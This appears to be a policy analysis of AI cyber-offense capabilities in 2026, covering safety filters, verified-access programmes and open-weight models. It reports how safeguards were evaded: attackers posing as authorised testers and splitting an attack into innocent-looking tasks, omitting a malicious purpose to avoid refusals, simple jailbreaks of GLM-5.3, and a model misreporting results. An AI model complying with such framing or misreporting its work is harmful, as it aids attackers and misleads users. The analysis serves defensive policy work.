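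The remaining mistakes seem to have lowered Fable 5.1's scores on work unrelated to security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a benchmark of 66 scientific and engineering tasks, none of them about security, on which Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened, so the gap may be smaller with the current filters. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference has a standard error of almost three if the errors are independent. The true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

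Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. If both reductions applied to the same users, someone who used to hit 100 blocks would have hit 40 after September and 16 after November. Penetration testing and exploit writing remain blocked.

A filter may block fewer requests because it has become more precise or because it lets more attacks through. Suppose that 10,000 requests include 50 attacks, and that a filter blocks 1,000 requests, including 49 of the attacks. A more precise filter might reduce blocks by 60%, to 400, and still catch the same 49 attacks. The developer could get the same reduction by raising the old filter's cut-off, but the filter might then catch only 35 attacks.

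The claim of equal robustness therefore matters more than the 60%. Fable 5.1's filters had already reached the ceiling of Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so the test cannot show whether a later filter is slightly worse against determined attackers. Only people who keep trying to break the filters can show that, and Anthropic now runs a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. If the claim is right, Anthropic removed an obstacle for defenders without helping attackers, which would be worth doing however many flaws software contains.

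### Biology, where there is nothing to patch

Fable 5 launched with even broader filters for biology than for cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 handled most biology and chemistry requests, because Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly and could not yet separate dangerous research from ordinary questions. Biology, like cybersecurity, is dual use. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) notes that making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and that a common blood-pressure drug came from research on snake venom.

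On August 6, Anthropic announced a change that cut biology interventions by about 85%. It had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for which content the classifier allows, so that people could ask about symptoms or lab results. Dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. The change did not make people less vulnerable to disease, which can't be patched like a software flaw, and Anthropic did not claim that vaccines or other defences had improved.

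The cyber filters changed in much the same way as the biology filters. Both began broad, and Anthropic then reduced mistaken blocks while keeping the most dangerous work off limits. Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by 60% and biology blocks by a further 40% or so. Better classifiers can explain both reductions, while more secure software could explain only the cyber one, and Anthropic did not give it as a reason. In August, Anthropic described Glasswing as a "window of time" for defenders to repair software before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. By that account, the window ends when similar models spread, whether or not the repairs are finished.

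## OpenAI and Anthropic: fewer restrictions for verified defenders

Filters that block penetration testing for the public also block legitimate testers, so OpenAI and Anthropic check who users are and loosen the restrictions for those who pass. This lets defenders use the blocked capabilities before software is secure enough for everyone to have them.

### Matching access to the model and the user

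Policy researchers call this differential access, which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They describe three approaches, from open to closed. Under promote access, a developer releases a model freely and may pay for defenders to use it. This approach suits weak models and those no better than what anyone can already download. Managed access, for more dangerous capabilities, adds identity checks and controls on what each user may do. Under deny by default, only a few vetted defenders get the capability, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

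The right approach also depends on the defender. A developer considers how securely an organisation could use the model and how many others depend on that organisation. A large cloud provider can use the model securely and has many customers who depend on it. A rural water utility is critical to its town but may have nobody who can run the model safely. Someone else can use the model on the utility's behalf, for instance to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, without giving the utility access.

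Some defenders get the capability even under a deny-by-default policy. If a developer refused everyone, defenders would have nothing comparable when attackers stole a model or built their own. The number of flaws left in software affects how dangerous a capability is, but it is not a separate test in this framework.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives as one reason that the same security work can serve both attackers and defenders. The company also expected other developers to release capable models soon, including open-weight ones, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first.

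In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can examine compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says defence should scale "in lockstep" with the models' abilities, so each stronger model should come with stronger safeguards and more help for verified defenders. It also says the company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria that software can increasingly check.

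By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how they differ, using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that checks for the flaw. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

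The request to attack the live site contained a domain name but no evidence that the user owned it. OpenAI's verification confirms a user's identity but not their permission to attack a particular system. The company relies on its terms of use and monitoring for that.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general model without the filters around it, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

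| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol had also learned in training to refuse such requests. The test provides little evidence about Blue's performance in ordinary defensive work, where it can be powerful. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, a startup founder with a hobbyist's interest in security, used Blue for two hours and found a severe flaw in software that the Ubuntu operating system relies on.

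OpenAI then became more restrictive, even with people it had verified. In September it concluded that its next model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get the model's advanced security abilities first, and Blue users would get them later. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that in November OpenAI released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity checks and monitoring.

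OpenAI said in May that it expected to widen access as its verification and monitoring improved. It did not make wider access depend on how much software people had repaired, and Anthropic did not set that condition for its public filters either.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

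| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Penetration testing firms and organisations' own attack-testing teams | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids or flight software |
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits, building attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
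| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual can get Defense Access with a government-issued photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Red Team Access is only for organisations and requires more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Organisations must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use.

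Some activities stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, and physical damage. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks still apply to red teams that try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. Most power companies and banks don't need Specialized Access, because Defense Access covers protecting their own systems.

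To test how much difference the tiers make, Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times under each setting.

| Setting | Trials | Blocked at some point | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No verification | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 50 | 0 | 34 |

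Without verification, the filters stopped every trial at the first prompt. Since the challenges are attacks, the 46 blocks under Defense Access are mostly a good result. They suggest that a dishonest person with Defense Access would struggle to complete an attack, though the model succeeded in all four trials that the filters didn't stop. Trials that the filters stopped late might also have given an attacker something useful. Anthropic says Defense Access still interrupts legitimate work, but the test doesn't measure how often.

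Within six months of withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave far more people access to its strongest models, even though open-source maintainers still had a large backlog of its vulnerability reports. Like OpenAI, it widened access because it knew more about its users.

### Products that return only a patch or an alert

Verification does little to help organisations that have no security staff, so both companies also let defenders benefit from a model without prompting it themselves. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a person can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if the person receives only a particular output, such as a patch or a security alert. For example, a hospital that buys a monitoring tool built on Mythos gets warnings about intruders but cannot prompt the model to write an exploit.

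Security companies need separate approval from Anthropic for each such product. In a managed service, the company's staff use the model and review its output before sending it to customers. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool that runs the model in the background, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

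OpenAI has let security vendors build its models into their products since June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI also sells its own security tools, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two of them. One attacks a customer's web applications within set boundaries to confirm which flaws are real, and the other prepares patches for engineers to review.

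These products limit access to exploits better than they limit knowledge of flaws. Anthropic's Claude Security gives each finding a severity rating and a suggested fix, and the fix shows where the flaw is, just as PHP's patch did. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns. Someone who managed to scan another project's code would learn about its flaws before its users had a patch, but would still have to write the exploit.

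Alerts are the more useful output for downstream users. A hospital usually can't patch a scanner's software, but it can disconnect the scanner when a monitoring tool flags an attack on it.

### The August open letter

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for widespread AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, especially for suppliers of critical infrastructure. It also calls for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get capable defensive AI and practical help from security companies.

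The letter does not ask developers to lift restrictions for everyone. It recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the strongest ones for the hardest problems. Many signatories sell the tools it recommends, so they gain if governments follow its advice. Still, it sensibly proposes judging the effort by how many organisations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. These measures would show defenders' progress better than the number of accounts a developer has approved.

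### Small and foreign defenders

Defenders who qualify for access may still be unable to afford it. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported in June that high usage fees and changing access rules made it nearly impossible for small and medium-sized companies to use the most advanced American models consistently. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits, a much greater burden for a volunteer than for a bank. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* partly addresses this by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services.

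The experts in Axios' June report also said that companies can defend themselves without the most advanced models. If that is true, small companies lose less by being left out, and they would also gain less if developers lifted the restrictions for everyone.

Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because Anthropic won't give them Red Team Access, however good their record. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that from November 20, OpenAI stopped individuals from connecting their own software to Daybreak Blue, though they could still use it through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Justicz also thought OpenAI had recently made Blue worse at finding flaws.

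Some foreign defenders do have access. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Ukraine's digital ministry, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Poland's response team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik fixed them. Everyone on the list is an American ally or partner. A hospital in a country outside this group will benefit when someone else fixes flaws in PHP, but there may be nobody looking for flaws in the billing system that only its region uses.

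The US government can also take access away. In June, its export controls did so even for foreign nationals who worked for legitimate defenders. A European electricity company that wants Specialized Access has to accept that the US government will help review its application.

### Who chooses the trusted defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies compete partly on which models they can use, so a developer's choice of whom to trust can also affect which companies win customers. Developers also profit, because they can sell their strongest models without releasing them to the public.

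Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the telecoms company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that no single developer knows enough about every industry's equipment to choose well who should get access. Whole sectors could go unprotected because the developer overlooked them. They want public rules that settle who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who writes the rules. They model this on coordinated disclosure, which also began with private disputes and developed into shared standards. Comcast runs infrastructure and could benefit from such rules, but that does not make the point about overlooked sectors wrong.

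OpenAI agrees in principle. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company should not be the "sole determinants" of who gets its tools (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Anthropic's published tiers improve on Glasswing's original invitation-only access because applicants can see what evidence they need. But Anthropic wrote the criteria, judges the applications, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

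### Stolen accounts and stored secrets

Outsiders have already gained access to one of Anthropic's restricted models. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that a Discord group guessed the model's web address from the company's naming habits and used a contractor's access. Thieves already steal ordinary logins, and a login to a model that can write exploits is worth more to them than most.

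Both companies have tightened account security as they widened access. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access, and will ban the long-lived keys that programs use to connect to the model. These measures work well against thieves but do nothing about a verified tester who decides to attack someone, and Justicz had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. The tiers limit the damage such a tester can do. In Anthropic's test, the model completed 8% of the attack trials under Defense Access and 68% under Red Team Access, which is a good reason to ask far more of red teams.

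A developer can catch misuse by people who have passed the checks only if it can see what they do. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it retain data, unless their organisation has an exemption. The records may contain customers' code and unpatched flaws, which a thief could use to break into other people's systems. In November, Anthropic introduced redesigned monitoring that leaves conversations in the customer's own cloud, which spreads that risk instead of concentrating it at the developer.

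Defenders also worry about how the developer will use their data. In October OpenAI told members that, from November 29, it would train its models on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if they had switched training off. It said the training would also strengthen its safeguards. After an immediate backlash, it promised a way to opt out. Infobae reported that some specialists said they would leave the programme anyway. Researchers who move to an unmonitored model gain privacy, but the developer can no longer see that work.

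### Whether verification is enough

Verified access weakens the case for lifting restrictions for everyone. In the earlier example with hardened software, an unrestricted release caused $5 million of harm and saved defenders $6 million, for a net gain of $1 million. Suppose verified access, with no leaks, already gives defenders $5 million of that saving. Opening the model to everyone would then add only $1 million of benefit and still cause $5 million of harm, a net loss of $4 million. The better these programmes work, the more secure software has to become before a general release is worthwhile.

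Verification could indefinitely replace a general relaxation of safeguards on penetration testing and exploit writing. Few people outside security work need a model to break into a live system, and those who do can usually show who they are and what they are working on. Verification is a poor substitute when filters interrupt ordinary programming. A developer whose request for secure code sets off a filter may not think of the work as security, and so may not apply for verification. That developer needs a more accurate classifier.

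The calculation assumes that the programmes reach most defenders. OpenAI puts Daybreak's membership only in the "thousands", so much of the $6 million may still be out of reach. The calculation also assumes that the attackers the programmes exclude have no good alternative. In recent tests of simulated network attacks, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's best restricted model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Where the gap is that small, checking users keeps few attackers from the capability, while defenders who fail the checks or never apply still lack it.

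## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: capable models anyone can download

Checking users' identities keeps a capability from attackers only while they can't get it elsewhere. Their most likely alternative is an open-weight model, because once developers publish a model's parameters, they can't ban users, watch for misuse or withdraw it. Two Chinese models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, show how much capability attackers can get this way, and how soon.

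### What GLM-5.2 can do

Z.ai, a Beijing company, published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber ability as similar to Claude Opus 4.6's, which came out in February.

One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the three American models with their filters off, so the public could not have got those results from them.

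GLM-5.2 needs no such preparation. It never refused in ten exploit-building tasks, though it refused most of a separate set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, so an attacker mainly has to leave the purpose out. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can also remove its refusals altogether. Someone without verified access may therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

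Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate with a different method. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated company network, where Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

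The comparison with Opus 4.6 was reassuring in June because Opus 4.6 had almost never turned Firefox flaws into working exploits. The best freely available model therefore did not yet have the exploit-writing ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

The reassurance lasted about ten weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with an exploit-building ability like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between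 64% and 100% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 stronger than any open-weight model it had tested. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once. The best closed models are still far ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 with Red Team Access completed about two-thirds of its trials on a ten-challenge version of the same benchmark. Irregular also noticed that GLM-5.3 often found planted flaws by recalling the original open-source code, a shortcut closed models also use. This helped in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, so GLM-5.3 may do worse on private code it has never seen.

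### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took a different precaution by trying to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself worse at hacking. It announced the model on October 23 and published it on November 4. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at exploiting flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this skill. The company traced the skill to security content in its general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding material.

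Moonshot then used its own test to measure the effect. The test covers recently published flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
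| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved. If the test is that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the removal, which could easily be chance.

More training added 57 points to K3's score, while removing the attack material lowered it by fewer than ten, if the drop is real. Most of the hacking skill apparently came from learning to write and run code, as Anthropic had said of Mythos Preview. A developer that wants a strong coding model can therefore remove only part of its hacking ability. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model on the missing material.

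Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. By its account, K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic and OpenAI offer those models with safeguards that block exploit writing, while K3.1 Pro's users can use it however they like. A better baseline is DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download and which scored slightly higher on Moonshot's test, so K3.1 Pro added little by comparison. But two developers can each justify a release by pointing to the other's model, which leaves two capable hacking tools that nobody can recall.

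Downloading a model is also easier than running it. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, and K3.1 Pro has roughly four times as many. Both need data-centre hardware, so most criminals would have to rent machines from a company that might notice what they were doing. GLM-5.3 lowers this barrier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it has only 320 billion parameters and is better at attacks than GLM-5.2.

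### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Barry, of Epoch AI, did this for GLM-5.3 with an index of cyber tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI also has an index for general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability on December 3. CAISI's figure in the table is the time between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2.

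| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | the best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The lag in cyber ability was longer in 2025, when AISI measured it at six to ten months. Raschka's estimate of 93 days is the shortest, but it covers general ability, and K3.1 Pro's maker tried to limit that model's hacking skill. The estimate therefore does not establish a three-month lag in cyberattacks.

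How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions, so the private figure is probably closer to what an attacker would experience on an unfamiliar target.

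On some tasks, open models lag behind closed ones little or not at all. The security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several newly built web applications and had seven models search for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% in every run, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The other five models were closed ones from Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the test did not include Anthropic's. The results still fit the pattern from Mythos Preview, where weaker models did well at recognising flaws but fell behind at exploiting them. In July's joint British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on building exploits, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

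Anthropic forecast in June that other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or December at the earliest. By Anthropic's own account, they arrived by September. Barry's estimate fits the forecast better. A lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with models from around February, so on that index it had not quite reached Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The two judgements differ because Anthropic was describing one ability, building complete exploits, while Barry was averaging over several.

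Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that the lag could grow again, to nine months, because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers were getting better at preventing distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder, though several leading Chinese developers deny the practice. If the accusation is right, releasing a model behind cyber filters still speeds up the spread of hacking ability, since rivals can train on its general coding answers, which no cyber filter would block. Withholding the model entirely would delay them for longer.

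### What attackers use

Developers' threat reports are the best record of how attackers use AI, and they are mostly about closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The group had told the model it was running authorised security tests and had split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. The model also reported finding passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A few months earlier, Anthropic had described a single criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

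A less alarming report from OpenAI in October 2025 found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, but were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. A month later, Google reported that Russian military hackers had built malware that used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to write its commands as it ran.

These reports are about a year old, and attackers have since gone further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in August, suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country. In early December, some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

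The Chinese group's effort to deceive Claude in 2025 is a small piece of evidence for restrictions. The group could have used an open-weight model without any deception, but it evidently thought the better model was worth the trouble and the risk of being caught. However, threat reports are biased towards closed models, because Anthropic can see what its customers do but nobody can see what a criminal does with GLM-5.3 on a private server. Few attacks with open-weight models would be reported even if they were common.

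Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report of a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. Blocking exploit writing should help most in the weeks after a patch, but much of that benefit is lost for any flaw that an open-weight model can exploit.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

The R Street Institute objects that tiered access shuts out defenders without stopping attackers. This argument became more persuasive once good open-weight models existed, and the difference in price strengthens it. In the network-attack tests where DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's restricted one, an attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, according to The Geek. On this view, attackers already have a cheap tool that never refuses, and the filters mainly slow down people who follow the rules.

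The best example of this is from July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its security team first sent the records of the attack to leading commercial models to work out what the intruder had done. The records contained real attack commands and exploit code, so they were blocked by the providers' filters, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

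The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours what would normally take days. Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, told SecureWorld that the asymmetry stood out because the defenders' tools had restrictions and the attacking AI had none.

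The filters clearly failed here, but Hugging Face needed to analyse logs and malware, not write exploits. Anthropic's scheme for Fable 5 counts that analysis as benign, and a more accurate classifier would have allowed it without helping attackers. Diana Kelley of Noma Security describes a different problem in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, saying that no leading developer offered incident responders a verified way around the filters.

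Kelley's complaint was too sweeping even in July, because OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was already running. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, but that is still too long for a team that applies after a break-in. Verified access works in an emergency only for organisations that enrolled beforehand, and a small company that doesn't expect to be attacked probably won't have enrolled.

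Hugging Face also preferred GLM-5.2 because the records included stolen credentials, and running the model itself kept them inside the company. Using a hosted American model would have meant sending them to another company, even if that model had no filters. Open-weight models therefore let defenders keep sensitive data in-house, which looser safeguards on hosted models can't do. Hugging Face got this benefit from a model about four months behind the leading ones.

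Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that defensive systems built to stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue is right about defenders like Hugging Face, which has engineers who can set up a large model during an emergency, but Papadatos is right about most hospitals, which have nobody who could.

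### Abilities spread, but the leaders move on

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. More developers can then afford to reach that level (the access effect), while the richest developers can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). As a result, an ability spreads to many developers while the leaders discover new ones. The claim that attackers will get capable models anyway is therefore misleading, because it treats "capable" as a fixed level.

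In 2026, while open-weight models were catching up with Mythos Preview, AISI built a harder simulation called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took about 15 hours. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had automatic protection but no people responding to alarms, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, if the lag stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by about the middle of 2027. Until then, OpenAI's safeguards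 keep most attackers from using that ability.

Restrictions on the newest models mostly help organisations that have already done a good deal to protect themselves, and everyone who relies on well-defended software such as browsers. In the joint test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated company network on average, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. TechInformed reports that the agencies concluded K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone had given it a way in. A bank with a well-defended network therefore gains more from restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra than a clinic with old, unpatched servers, which gains little because a model that is already free may be enough to break in.

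In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that as AI gets cheaper and more people can build a given ability, permanently keeping it from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls. She proposed relying instead on "adaptation buffers", the periods between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, which society should use to prepare. Toner accepts that attackers will get these models, but her argument still leaves a reason to restrict them for a while, provided that somebody does the preparing.

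### What a delay is worth

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the preparation. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 severe flaws, and that defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws every four months. When an equally capable open-weight model arrives, attackers can use whatever is left:

remaining flaws = 1,000 × 0.5^(months of delay ÷ months needed to fix half)

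After seven months, about 297 flaws remain (0.5^(7 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.297). The table compares this with shorter delays and slower repair. The two-week row matches how long Z.ai held back GLM-5.3.

| Delay | Half fixed every 4 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 923 | 974 |
| 3 months | 595 | 841 |
| 7 months | 297 | 667 |

Three months of fast repair leaves fewer flaws than seven months of slow repair. If the delay is three months and repair is slow, extending the delay by four months removes another 174 flaws, while speeding up repair removes another 246. Without any repair, attackers would find the same 1,000 flaws whenever they got the model, so the delay would only postpone the harm.

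Glasswing's open-source figures suggest a patching pace between the two columns at best. Maintainers had a backlog of 1,499 reported flaws on May 22 and patched 532 by November 2. Even if all those patches fixed flaws in that backlog, halving it would take about eight and a half months, and about 565 of 1,000 flaws would remain after a seven-month delay. Companies that repair their own code are faster. These figures don't include the time users take to install patches, so more flaws remain open on users' machines.

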